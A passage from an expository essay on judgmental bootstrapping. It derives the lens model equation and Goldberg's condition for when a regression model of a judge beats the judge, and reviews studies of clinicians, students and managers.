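# When imitating an individual expert improves on that expert and when it locks in their errors

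## What it means to replace a professional with a model of that professional

Judgmental bootstrapping replaces a professional with a statistical model of that professional's judgments. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s for tasks such as diagnosis and university admissions, where a person combines several pieces of information into one rating. The analyst builds the model from the person's ratings, without using any record of which ones turned out to be right.

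A clinical psychologist, for example, may have to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each patient's file holds eleven scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. The psychologist reads several hundred files and rates each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. An analyst then uses ordinary linear regression to predict the psychologist's ratings from the eleven scores, which gives eleven weights and a constant. The analyst can now rate a new patient without the psychologist, by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results to the constant. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinicians with formulas of this kind and found that the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician.

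This is surprising, because we would expect a copy of the psychologist's judgment to be worse than the original. She was the formula's only source, so it cannot contain any fact about psychosis that she lacked. Eleven weights and a sum can also capture only a crude version of how a trained person reads a profile. Clinicians of the time believed that MMPI scores had to be read as a pattern, with the meaning of one score depending on the others.

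A model can outperform the professional because some of what it leaves out was making her judgments worse. A psychologist who rates the same file on Monday and again on Friday will often give it two different ratings, because she is tired or distracted, or because the previous file was dramatic. These variations have nothing to do with the patient, so on average they can only make the ratings less accurate. A regression over hundreds of files mostly averages them away and leaves a steady version of her own rule. The formula beats her if the variations reduced her accuracy more than the lost pattern-reading improved it. The lens model equation, which psychologists derived in 1964, gives this condition exactly.

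### Two models with the same form

In this literature, a *judge* is anyone who makes professional judgments, such as a clinician or a loan officer. A *cue* is recorded information about a case that both the judge and the model can use, such as one MMPI score. The *criterion* is the true state or outcome the judge tries to predict. *Validity* is the correlation between the criterion and either the judge's judgments or a model's predictions. It is 1 when the two have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

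Two different models can then take the same form:

$$\hat{Y} = a + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_nX_n$$

The X's are the cues. For a *judge model*, the analyst chooses the weights that bring the sum as close as possible to the judge's ratings. An *outcome model* is fitted the same way, but to the criterion instead of the ratings. With enough data, an outcome model gives a worthless cue a weight near zero, while a judge model gives it whatever weight the judge does. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a 1984 study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions rose with a patient's suspiciousness (a correlation of .49), but actual assaults had no relation to it (−.03). A judge model of those psychiatrists would keep predicting more violence from suspicious patients for as long as it was used.

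Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the most famous work in this area, concerns outcome models, though its result is easy to mistake for evidence about judgmental bootstrapping. Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas, and the formula won or tied in every one, as Dawes (1972) recounts in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. Researchers had expected the formula's accuracy to be a minimum that experienced clinicians would exceed, but Dawes remarks that it turned out to be a maximum. The result was a blow to clinical psychology, but it is not paradoxical, because the formulas were derived from records of what had happened to patients. A judge model lacks that information, so Meehl's result does not show that one would work.

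Dawes advises fitting an outcome model and ignoring the judge when a reasonable sample of outcomes exists. Armstrong agrees that judge models are for cases where outcome data are missing or poor. Such cases are common. A psychologist on a suicide hotline only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company opening its first shop in a distant country, where it has no sales to learn from. In that study, 1,440 online participants in the United States estimated average monthly high temperatures in cities around the world, with no feedback. Models of the participants' estimates improved accuracy, most of all in the hardest setting, cities in the Southern Hemisphere. The participants were not experts, and the researchers did know the real temperatures, but they used them only to measure accuracy,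 not to build the models.

Averaging the judgments of many experts is a separate remedy that reduces some of the same inconsistency. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study of 16 insurance managers who judged job candidates from case files. On new cases, the correlation between a manager's judgments and a linear formula of the cues ranged from .45 to .70. For the average of all 16 managers' judgments, it was .74. Averaging also cancels much of what is peculiar to each expert, which a model of one judge cannot do. But it requires every expert to judge every new case, while a model of one judge takes up that expert's time only once. An analyst can do both by fitting a model to the panel's average.

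### Four kinds of error in five cases

An invented example separates the kinds of error. A psychiatrist estimates how many days each of five new patients will stay in hospital. A month later, having forgotten his answers, he estimates again from the same files. In this example, the true length of stay depends only on how severe the illness is.

| Patient | Severity | Also in the file | Actual days | First estimate | Second estimate | Mean of the two | Colleagues' average |
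|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mild | | 20 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 20 |
| B | moderate | | 30 | 39 | 31 | 35 | 30 |
| C | severe | | 40 | 37 | 53 | 45 | 40 |
| D | moderate | lives alone | 30 | 29 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| E | severe | suspicious | 40 | 59 | 51 | 55 | 50 |

*Occasion noise* is the variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. For example, the psychiatrist's two estimates differ by 8 days for patient A and by 16 days for patient C. *Level bias* is a steady tendency to judge too high or too low across all cases. Over both sessions, the psychiatrist's estimates average 37 days and the true stays average 32, so his level bias is 5 days.

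His estimates for patient D show a *stable idiosyncratic error*, one that a judge repeats on certain kinds of case and that other judges do not share. He usually estimates 5 days too many, which would put D at about 35, but he averages 25. He apparently believes that people who live alone go home early. His colleagues do not, and they get D right. His estimates for patient E are 10 days above his usual excess, but this is a *shared error*. His colleagues are also 10 days too high, because most of the profession thinks suspicious patients stay longer.

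Now fit a regression to all ten of his estimates, scoring severity as 1, 2 or 3. The result is:

$$\text{days} = 15 + 10 \times \text{severity} - 10 \times \text{lives alone} + 10 \times \text{suspicious}$$

The outcome model for the same patients is just 10 + 10 × severity. Comparing it with the model of the professional shows what happened to each error. The level bias is the extra 5 in the professional model's constant. The mistake about living alone and the profession's mistake about suspicion each have their own coefficient. Only the occasion noise has disappeared, because it was unrelated to any of the cues.

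The psychiatrist's estimates correlate .80 with the actual stays in either session. The judge model's predictions correlate .87, and the gain comes entirely from applying his own rule, mistakes included, the same way each time. The average of his colleagues' estimates correlates .94 because it is free of his odd idea about living alone, and it is no higher because it still contains the shared error. Level bias doesn't affect any of these figures, because a correlation does not change when every estimate goes up by the same amount, a limitation that Doherty and colleagues point out in the standard analysis. The 5-day bias would still matter to a hospital planning its beds from these estimates.

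The psychiatrist's lapses cancel exactly in the numbers above, but with real data that takes many cases (Armstrong suggests more than 100 when cues overlap). And a model can reproduce a stable error only if the error follows cues that the model has, in a form it can express. If the psychiatrist misjudges patients who remind him of his brother, the model can't reproduce the error because the file doesn't record the resemblance. If he errs only with elderly patients who live alone, a plain weighted sum will spread a smaller error across all patients who are elderly or live alone. The model can miss his insights for the same reasons. What a regression leaves unexplained is therefore a mixture of occasion noise and any steady habits, good or bad, that the formula could not capture. Doherty and colleagues use the whole unexplained part as an estimate of occasion noise, which is too simple. Isolating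 the noise requires showing the judge the same case twice.

### From corn judges to cloned behaviour

The earliest judge model in Armstrong's history of the method concerns corn. Henry A. Wallace, later vice president of the United States, began testing the accepted ways of choosing seed corn on his family's farm while he was a student, according to *Henry Wallace and statistics* (Kempthorne, 1993). In 1923 he published an analysis of expert corn judges, drawing on a 1917 study by Hughes in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but the model's ratings correlated only weakly with actual yield. One reason was that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear, and the model reproduced this shared error. *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* (Love and Wentz,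 1917) found that length and most of the other features measured were of no value for judging seed corn. Hughes did not report the experts' own accuracy, so we can't tell whether the model was more accurate than they were, but it did show the judges what they were overrating.

Psychologists took up the method seriously after Hoffman (1960) named it and carefully stated its limits in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. He borrowed the word *paramorphic* from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so knowing the chemical formula is not enough to know the structure. In the same way, an equation may predict a clinician's judgments very well without describing how the clinician thinks. Two equations that look different can even give identical predictions for every case, so data on the judgments could not show which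 one the clinician was "using".

Hoffman also isolated occasion noise by having two of his judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rate the same profiles again several days later. For one judge, a weighted sum of the cues accounted for nearly everything that was consistent in the ratings. For the other, 17.7% of the variance was still unexplained after Hoffman had allowed for the judge's own inconsistency. Two judges are a tiny sample, but the second shows that what a linear model leaves unexplained can include more than noise.

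Another of Hoffman's cases points the opposite way. A counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scales. He said he looked for an overall pattern and counted some scales only in pairs, when both were extreme. Hoffman built a formula from that description, and its predictions correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings. Predictions from a plain weighted sum of the scales correlated .91. Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but by his own argument the result cannot prove that the psychologist was adding up scores in his head.

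Hoffman used the model to study judges. In 1961 Yntema and Torgerson proposed putting it in the judge's place, and researchers in several fields independently arrived at the same idea during that decade. In a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, Cronbach and Gleser expected the computer's version of a judge to be somewhat more valid than the judge because it was more consistent, but they warned that if judges shared misconceptions, the computer would also weight the information wrongly. Dudycha and Naylor wrote in 1966 that, once researchers have obtained a person's strategy, "the human should be removed from the system". Dawes brought the separate studies together in 1971 and coined the term *bootstrapping*, from the idea that forecasters could lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated resampling method, hence the longer name *judgmental bootstrapping*.

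In machine learning, the same operation is called *behaviour cloning*. Engineers use supervised learning to train a system to reproduce the action a demonstrator took in each situation. The situation corresponds to the cues, the action to the rating, and the demonstrator to the judge. For example, engineers can train a driving system on camera images, each paired with the steering angle a human driver chose, without using any data on whether the driver arrived safely. The resulting system is a judge model whose cues are pixels.

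Cloning an expert with a neural network differs from the 1960s version in two ways that affect what gets copied. First, a neural network can represent combinations of cues that a weighted sum cannot, so it can keep more of the expert's skill at reading patterns, but also more of their stable errors. With too few examples, it will fit some of their lapses as well. Second, a regression gives one central estimate for each case, while a cloned system often assigns a probability to each possible action and picks one at random in those proportions. If the system has learned to predict the demonstrator's lapses, this sampling will reproduce some of them.

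## The equation that says when the model beats the judge

We need a common unit to compare the lapses a judge model leaves out with the knowledge it loses. Psychologists make this comparison with the *lens model*, an account of judgment that Egon Brunswik developed while studying visual perception.

A person looking at a distant tree cannot see directly how far away it is. She infers the distance from cues such as the size of the image on her retina and how hazy the tree looks, each of which is only roughly related to distance. Brunswik's diagram puts the true distance on the left, her judgment on the right and the cues in between. Lines fan out from the distance to the cues and converge at the judgment, like light passing through a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider.

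In the two halves of the diagram, the criterion and the judgment are each a separate function of the same cues, plus whatever the cues leave unexplained. An analyst can therefore fit a regression to each half and measure how similar the two are.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, brought the lens model to clinical judgment in 1955. In his data, ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. Dhami and Mumpower report in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (2018) that the best weighted sum of four Rorschach scores correlated .479 with measured IQ, and the median clinician's estimates correlated .470. But a clinician could reach .47 either by applying good weights inconsistently or by making up for poor weights with insight. In 1964, Hursch, Hammond and Hursch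 published the first version of an equation that separates these possibilities, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch*.

### Splitting the judge's validity into two parts

Suppose that for each case in a set we have the cues, the judge's judgment $Y_s$ and the criterion $Y_e$. (The *s* stands for "subject" and the *e* for "environment".) If we rescale the judgments and the criterion so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlations stay the same, and the judge's validity, $r_a$, equals the average of $Y_e \times Y_s$ over the cases.

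Now fit the outcome model to the criterion and the judge model to the judgments, using the same cues:

$$Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$$

The terms with hats are the models' predictions. The ε's are *residuals*, the parts the models don't explain. Four correlations describe how these quantities are related.

| Symbol | Name | Correlation between |
|---|---|---|
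| $R_e$ | environmental predictability | the outcome model's predictions and the criterion |
| $R_s$ | linear consistency | the judge model's predictions and the judgments |
| $G$ | matching | the two models' predictions |
| $C$ | residual agreement | the two residuals |

The derivation needs two facts about ordinary regression. First, a residual is uncorrelated with every cue, because otherwise changing a cue's weight would have improved the fit. It is therefore also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, including the other model's predictions. Second, a model with a multiple correlation of $R_e$ accounts for a share $R_e^2$ of the variance, so its predictions have a standard deviation of $R_e$ and its residuals have one of $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. The same holds on the judge's side with $R_s$.

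Multiplying out $Y_e \times Y_s$ and averaging over the cases gives four terms:

$$r_a = \overline{\hat{Y}_e\hat{Y}_s} + \overline{\hat{Y}_e\varepsilon_s} + \overline{\varepsilon_e\hat{Y}_s} + \overline{\varepsilon_e\varepsilon_s}$$

The two middle terms pair one model's predictions with the other model's residuals, so they are zero. Each remaining term is the average product of two quantities with a mean of 0, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The result is Tucker's equation:

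$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first part is the accuracy that comes from the judge's weighted-sum rule. It depends on how closely that rule's predictions match those of the best rule, how well the best rule predicts the outcome, and how closely the judge follows their own rule. The second part is the accuracy that comes from departing from that rule. It is positive when the judge goes above their own rule's prediction in cases where the outcome is also higher than the best rule predicts.

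$G$ measures how similar the two models' predictions are, and it can be high even when their weights differ. Suppose two cues correlate at .80, the criterion depends only on one of them, and the judge uses only the other. $G$ is then .80, even though the judge has both weights wrong.

The judge model's own validity, $r_m$, is the correlation between $\hat{Y}_s$ and the criterion. The average product of the two is $G\,R_e\,R_s$, by the same steps as before. Turning an average product into a correlation means dividing by both standard deviations, which are $R_s$ for the predictions and 1 for the criterion. That leaves

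$$r_m = G\,R_e$$

So the model has the same matching and the same environment as the judge, but the factor $R_s$ drops out. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe $G\,R_e$ as the validity the judge's strategy would have if applied with perfect consistency.

If the residuals are unrelated, $C$ is zero and the judge's validity is the product of matching, predictability and consistency, as Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) point out in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*. That equals the model's validity multiplied by $R_s$. A judge with an $R_s$ of .80 would have 80% of her own model's validity, whatever the task.

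### Goldberg's condition

Goldberg subtracted the judge's validity from the model's:

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model is more accurate when this difference is positive, which means when

$$G\,R_e(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by not following her own rule exactly. Followed exactly, the rule would give her an accuracy of $G\,R_e$, but she gets only a fraction $R_s$ of that from it. The right side is the accuracy she gains by departing from the rule. That gain depends on how much of the criterion the outcome model leaves unexplained, how far her judgments depart from her rule, and how strongly those departures correlate with the unexplained part.

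The same departures appear on both sides. Every departure from the rule costs the judge some of the rule's accuracy, whether it comes from tiredness or from a real insight, so an insight has to be good enough to pay for the disturbance it causes. Dividing through gives the value of $C$ at which judge and model are equally accurate:

$$C^* = G \times \frac{R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

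### Two judges and their break-even points

Across 259 judgment tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found averages of $G$ = .81, $R_e$ = .79 and $R_s$ = .80. With these values, the judge model's validity is .81 × .79 = .64. The judge loses a fifth of that, or .128, through inconsistency, but gains .368 × $C$, because $\sqrt{1-.79^2}$ is .613, $\sqrt{1-.80^2}$ is .600, and their product is .368. The judge therefore matches the model when $C$ is .128 ÷ .368, or about .35.

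A correlation of .35 between the two sets of residuals is hard to reach, because the judge's residuals contain all her lapses and the criterion's contain all the luck, and neither can contribute to the correlation. With a $C$ of .05, the average in the same data, this judge would have a validity of .53, which is .11 below her model's.

The typical clinician in Goldberg's study of psychosis had a $G$ of .68, an $R_e$ of .46 and an $R_s$ of .77. The model's validity is .31, and inconsistency lowers the clinician's validity by 23% of that, or .072. Each unit of $C$ adds .888 × .638 = .567 to the clinician's validity, so a $C$ of only about .13 would be enough to match the model. The clinicians' actual $C$ averaged .08. They had some knowledge that the formula missed, but not quite enough to make up for their inconsistency, and the typical model's validity was higher by about .03.

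The clinician was slightly less consistent than the judge in the first example, which helps the model. Yet the model's margin for error was much smaller. Most of the difference comes from the environment, as we can see by keeping $G$ at .81 and $R_s$ at .80 and changing only $R_e$:

| Environmental predictability ($R_e$) | Judge model's validity | Break-even $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | .24 | .08 |
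| .46 | .37 | .14 |
| .60 | .49 | .20 |
| .79 | .64 | .35 |
| .90 | .73 | .56 |
| .97 | .79 | above 1 |

When the cues predict the criterion poorly, consistently applying even the best weighted sum of them gains little, and that sum leaves more of the criterion for a judge to predict. Both effects lower the break-even point. In the last row, the break-even point is above 1, which no correlation can reach, so the judge cannot beat the model.

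A low $R_e$ doesn't mean that judges usually beat their models, because it can have two causes. The criterion may depend on patterns or facts that the outcome model misses and a good judge could detect. Or it may depend on chance, which no judge can predict, so $C$ stays near zero. Suppose that only a tenth of the variance the outcome model leaves unexplained depends on anything the judge could know. Then $C$ cannot exceed the square root of .1, or .32. If half the variance in the judge's own residuals also comes from lapses, the ceiling falls to .22. A judge with a $C$ of .22 would lose to the model in the first example and beat it in the second.

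### Limiting cases

If a judge follows a weighted sum perfectly, her $R_s$ is 1, both sides of Goldberg's condition are zero, and she and the model are identical. As $R_s$ approaches 1, the loss from inconsistency shrinks faster than the benefit of departing from the rule, so the break-even $C$ falls towards zero. If the judge in the first example had a $C$ of .20, her model would beat her by about .05 at an $R_s$ of .80, but she would beat it by only .01 at an $R_s$ of .99. A judge who seldom departs from her rule, and has some reason when she does, will beat her model by a margin too small to matter much.

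Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians into one composite judge, which raised $R_s$ to .89. The composite's $C$ was .13, above the break-even value of about .09, so the composite narrowly beat its own model.

At the other extreme, a weighted sum of the cues may predict the criterion perfectly. Then $R_e$ is 1 and the outcome model leaves no residual for the judge's departures to match. The model of the judge has validity $G$ and the judge has validity $G\,R_s$, so the model's validity is higher whenever $G$ is positive and the judge is at all inconsistent. This was true of the invented psychiatrist who estimated hospital stays. His model's validity was .87 and his $R_s$ was .92, so his own validity was .80.

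The third case is a judge whose rule points the wrong way, so that $G$ is negative. Consistency is now harmful, since a judge who applies a backward rule erratically does less damage than a model that applies it every time. With a $G$ of −.30, an $R_e$ of .50, an $R_s$ of .80 and a $C$ of zero, the judge's validity is −.12 and the model's is −.15. If the judge also has some real insight, the gap can be much wider. Raise $C$ to .30 and the judge's validity becomes slightly positive, at about .04, while the model's is still −.15. (A negative $C$ could reverse the order, but then both are bad.)

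In Goldberg's data, at least one model did worse than the clinician it imitated. In a sample of 181 patients, the least accurate clinician had a validity of .01 and the least accurate model had a validity of −.11, so that model was at least .12 below its clinician, whichever clinician that was. An analyst without outcome data could not have detected this.

### What the equation assumes

Tucker's equation holds whether a judge thinks in weighted sums, reads complicated patterns or flips a coin. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call it a mathematical identity, and the derivation above used only the properties of regression. The choice of a linear model does affect where each kind of knowledge appears in the equation. If a clinician correctly treats two MMPI scores as alarming only in combination, some of that skill will show up in $C$. If an analyst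 added the product of the two scores to both regressions as an extra cue, the equation would still hold, but the skill would count towards the first term and the judge model would include it. Dhami and Mumpower quote Hammond's later admission that he had overemphasised multiple regression, which the lens model does not require.

For the same reason, a low $R_s$ need not mean that the judge is erratic.

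Goldberg's condition also measures accuracy by correlation, so it does not account for level bias. Karelaia and Hogarth note that using correlations implicitly penalises errors by their square and treats errors in both directions alike. On a suicide hotline, where missing a caller in danger is far worse than a false alarm, a more valid model could still be the worse choice.

Estimating the weights also requires enough cases. The equation holds exactly in the sample used for fitting, however small, but the numbers may describe new cases badly. Dhami and Mumpower report an $R_e$ of .79 from an early application of the equation, in which clinicians predicted the IQs of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. Ten columns of random numbers would on average "explain" about a third of the variance among 30 patients, giving a multiple correlation of nearly .6. The usual correction for this lowers the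 .79 to about .65.

An overfitted outcome model mainly distorts how we divide $r_m$ between $G$ and $R_e$, since their product is the correlation between the judge model and the criterion. An overfitted judge model matters more in practice, because some of its weights reflect the judge's lapses on particular cases. In the sample where Goldberg's clinicians were most accurate, models fitted to all 200 patients beat their clinicians by .05 on average. When he fitted the same eleven weights to 33 patients and tested them on the rest, the advantage was .01.

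Finally, both regressions have to use the same cues. Otherwise one model's residuals may correlate with the other's predictions, in which case the two middle terms of the derivation don't vanish. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to judgments based on different sets of cues. The original equation still holds if the judge saw things that neither regression includes, but $C$ can then be large.

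Hammond's Rorschach data show how large the effect can be. When the clinicians could also read transcripts of what the patients had said, their median validity rose from .47 to .64. Because $G$ cannot exceed 1, no judge model built on the four scores could have had a validity above .479, so the median clinician with transcripts would have beaten any such model. $R_e$ therefore limits the accuracy of the judge model, but it limits the judge's own accuracy only when $C$ contributes nothing. Dhami and Mumpower describe $R_e$ as an upper limit on the judge's accuracy, but the median clinician here exceeded the limit set by the four scores.

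The condition is hard to apply because calculating $G$, $R_e$ and $C$ requires outcome data, which the analyst usually lacks. With only the judgments and cues, the analyst can calculate only $R_s$, so the case for replacing a particular judge has to rest on typical values of the other three in similar work. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, argued that these values slightly favour the model under almost any realistic conditions, and that analysts could therefore apply the method blindly. But Kaufmann and Wittmann's list of tasks includes several where the judges did better than their models, so the exceptions matter, and only experiments on tasks with known outcomes can show how much.

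## Experiments that set judges against their own models

Researchers have modeled the judgments of psychologists, students, factory managers and online volunteers on tasks with known outcomes, without using those outcomes to build the models. The models usually outperform the people they imitate, but often only by a small margin.

### An artificial task with a known rule

The proposal to replace a judge with a model of that judge came from work on computer systems. In *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, Yntema and Torgerson (1961), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, suggested that a person could tell a computer how he wanted decisions made and then let it make them. They added, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that the computer's decisions might sometimes be better than the ones he would have made by judging each case himself.

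Their participants learned to estimate the value of ellipses that varied in size, elongation and greyness. Two of these features had six levels and the third had five, which makes 180 different ellipses. After each estimate, the experimenters gave the true value. If the levels of the three features are *i*, *j* and *k*, the rule was

$$\text{value} = ij + jk + ik$$

according to Dawes. The effect of each feature therefore depends on the other two. One more step of size adds 2 points to an ellipse at level 1 on the other features, but 10 points to an ellipse at level 5 on both.

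By the end of training, one participant's estimates correlated .84 with the true values, and a linear model of his estimates correlated .89. (Dawes lists the .84 as an average, but Goldberg attributes it to a single participant.) Goldberg considered this extremely compelling evidence for the model, because the experimenters had deliberately chosen a rule that no weighted sum could match.

A weighted sum can still come very close to it. If we score the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, the best weighted sum accounts for 94% of the variance in value across the 180 ellipses. This is a correlation of .97, the same figure Dawes gives for a regression on the true values. The sum does well because more of any feature always raises the value, and the other features affect only how much. Its worst errors are at the extremes, where few of the 180 ellipses fall. It gives an ellipse at the lowest level of every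 feature a value of −13 instead of 3, and one at the highest level of every feature about 80 instead of 96.

So even a participant who had learned the full pattern could have used it to explain only the last 6% of the variance, and fairly small lapses would have outweighed that gain. If his departures from his own weighted-sum rule were all lapses, an $R_s$ of .94 would account for the whole gap between .84 and .89. The result is good evidence that a linear model can outperform the person it models on a non-linear task when each cue always points the same way, but not much evidence about tasks in which a high score is a good sign in some cases and a bad sign in others.

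The participant also learned the right answer after every trial, which few professionals do. For that reason, Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies with feedback from their review.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the idea on a real diagnostic problem, using data Paul Meehl had collected on 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and slightly under half were psychotic. Meehl had picked this problem because clinicians expected adding up scores to work very badly on it.

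The 29 judges were clinical psychologists of varying experience and training. They saw only the MMPI profiles and placed the patients at each site on an 11-step scale, with a fixed share on each step.

The clinicians' average validity was .28, and their models' was .31. The model was more accurate than its clinician in 25 of the 29 pairs, or 86%. The largest gain was .07, and no clinician beat their own model by more than .01. The most accurate model had a validity of .43, close to the .46 of the best possible weighted sum. It came from the third most accurate clinician.

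In that comparison, Goldberg fitted and tested the models on the same patients. He then repeated it with separate patients for fitting and testing. When he used half the patients for each, 86% of the models were still more accurate than their clinicians. The figure was 79% with 123 patients for fitting and 72% with 86, a tenth of the total. The average gain fell only from .03 to .02. An analyst could therefore have gotten most of the benefit from fewer than a hundred ratings per clinician.

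Goldberg reports a significance level below .001 for the 25 wins out of 29, but that calculation treats the clinicians as 29 independent trials. They all rated the same patients, so anything unusual about those patients could have tipped many of the comparisons the same way. The results for the separate sites suggest that this matters:

| Site | Patients | Mean validity of clinicians | Mean validity of models |
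|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | .43 | .42 |
| B | 77 | .16 | .18 |
| C | 103 | .26 | .29 |
| D | 42 | .15 | .25 |
| E | 181 | .20 | .13 |
| F | 166 | .20 | .25 |
| G | 200 | .43 | .48 |

All 29 models beat their clinicians at site G, but the clinicians clearly beat their models at site E. The MMPI scores were about as informative at site E as elsewhere, with an $R_e$ of .55, but $G$ was only .24, so the clinicians' usual weights suited these patients badly. Their departures from those weights were unusually good, with a $C$ of .19. For a clinician with the average values at this site, only about half of the validity came from the weighted-sum rule and the rest came from the departures. Such a clinician would have needed a $C$ of only about .06 to match the model.

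The scores probably related differently to the diagnosis at site E. Goldberg had earlier developed a formula for telling psychotic from neurotic patients by adding three MMPI scores and subtracting two. Its validity was .44 across all the patients but only .27 at this site. The clinicians apparently noticed something in these profiles that neither his formula nor their own usual weights captured.

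Site E also deserves to be taken seriously because its sample is one of three, with those from B and D, that Goldberg marks as uncontaminated. In research on tests, this normally means that the people who made the diagnoses had not seen the test scores. At a contaminated site, the "true" diagnosis may partly be another clinician's reading of the same profile. In the three uncontaminated samples, the model's advantage was .02, .10 and −.07, and the .10 comes from only 42 patients. When the three are weighted by number of patients, the clinicians have an advantage of about .02. Goldberg's study shows that a model of a clinician can be more accurate than the clinician, but the 86% makes the effect look more dependable than it was.

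### Why modelling did not help the average clinician

Goldberg's composite judge, the average of all 29 clinicians' judgments, had a validity of .35, compared with .28 for the typical clinician. A model of the composite did slightly worse than the composite itself, with a validity of .33.

This is because averaging the clinicians' judgments had already removed most of their lapses. The composite still departed from a weighted sum, but mostly because of habits that many of the clinicians shared, some of which were sound.

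Inconsistency lowered the composite's validity by .036, half as much as it lowered the typical clinician's, while departures from the rule raised the composite's validity by .052. Replacing the composite with its model therefore reduced validity, because the knowledge this discarded mattered more than the inconsistency it removed.

With fewer judges, more noise remains after averaging, so a model of the composite might still help. Goldberg mentions that Cooke tried to test this in 1967 with six MMPI experts, but Cooke's analyses did not allow a firm conclusion about validity.

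The clinicians' composite judgment was also more accurate than the typical clinician's model (validity of .35 against .31), so pooling the clinicians helped more than modelling them one at a time. A model of the composite has a validity only .02 lower than the composite itself, and using it means none of the 29 clinicians has to read new profiles.

The alternative would be to find the clinician whose model is best. The top model, at .43, easily beat the composite, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without outcome data. A clinician's $R_s$ was unrelated to accuracy, so choosing the most consistent clinician would not have worked. Agreement with the composite was more useful, but only for avoiding a bad model. Models of clinicians who resembled the composite did about as well as it did, while models of those who differed from it did either much better or much worse. Goldberg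 advised modeling the composite itself or the clinician closest to it when clinicians' time is scarce.

### Predicting success in graduate school

The largest gain in this group of studies came from an experiment that Wiggins and Kohen published in 1971 and Dawes summarises. Eighty psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students in their field. For each one they had ten cues, including aptitude scores, college grades, classmates' ratings of extroversion and the student's own rating of their conscientiousness. (Kaufmann and Wittmann list 98 judges and 110 profiles for the same study.) The judges' average validity was .33 and their models' was .50. Each of the 80 models predicted more accurately than the student it was based on.

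Wiggins, Gregory and Diller then repeated the experiment with 41 students at the University of Oregon. Forty of the 41 models were more accurate than the students they imitated, but the average gain was much smaller, from .37 to .43.

None of the judges chose students for a living. The two groups were about equally accurate, so most of the difference between the gains comes from the models. If the students' departures from their own rules contained no insight, dividing the judges' validity by their models' validity gives an $R_s$ of .66 at Illinois and .86 at Oregon. On that assumption, the Illinois students had better rules but followed them much less closely. A gain of .17 may therefore be what to expect from people who find a task unfamiliar and apply their ideas about it inconsistently.

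Dawes describes the design of his 1971 study in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Oregon's psychology department had admitted the students between 1964 and 1967, and in 1969 its faculty rated 111 of them on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Half the students had ratings from five or more faculty members, and the ratings were reliable. The cues were each student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admissions test), their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college.

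The admissions committee's average rating of the applicants correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings. A model of the committee correlated .25.

This is weak evidence, for two reasons. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could calculate the validity of its ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. In a sample that small, a correlation of .19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .56, and a difference of .06 means very little. The sample also contained only people whom the committee had admitted. It had presumably rated nearly all of them highly, and the narrow range of its ratings limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. The model's predictions would vary more, because they left out whatever else had persuaded the committee to admit someone with modest scores. This probably favoured the model in the comparison.

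### Managers' production plans

Management researchers arrived at the same method while studying how much a factory should produce each month and how many people it should employ. The standard approach was to model the firm's costs and calculate the best plan. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, instead took the coefficients of his decision rules from managers' past decisions and tried the rules on half a dozen cases.

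Bowman's theory was that experienced managers make good decisions on average but vary too much around that average. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, points out that the theory also implies that a rule derived from managers' behaviour could be better than an "optimal" rule, which is optimal only for a simplified model of the firm. If a manager has learned to avoid some cost that the model omits, the derived rule will reflect that habit.

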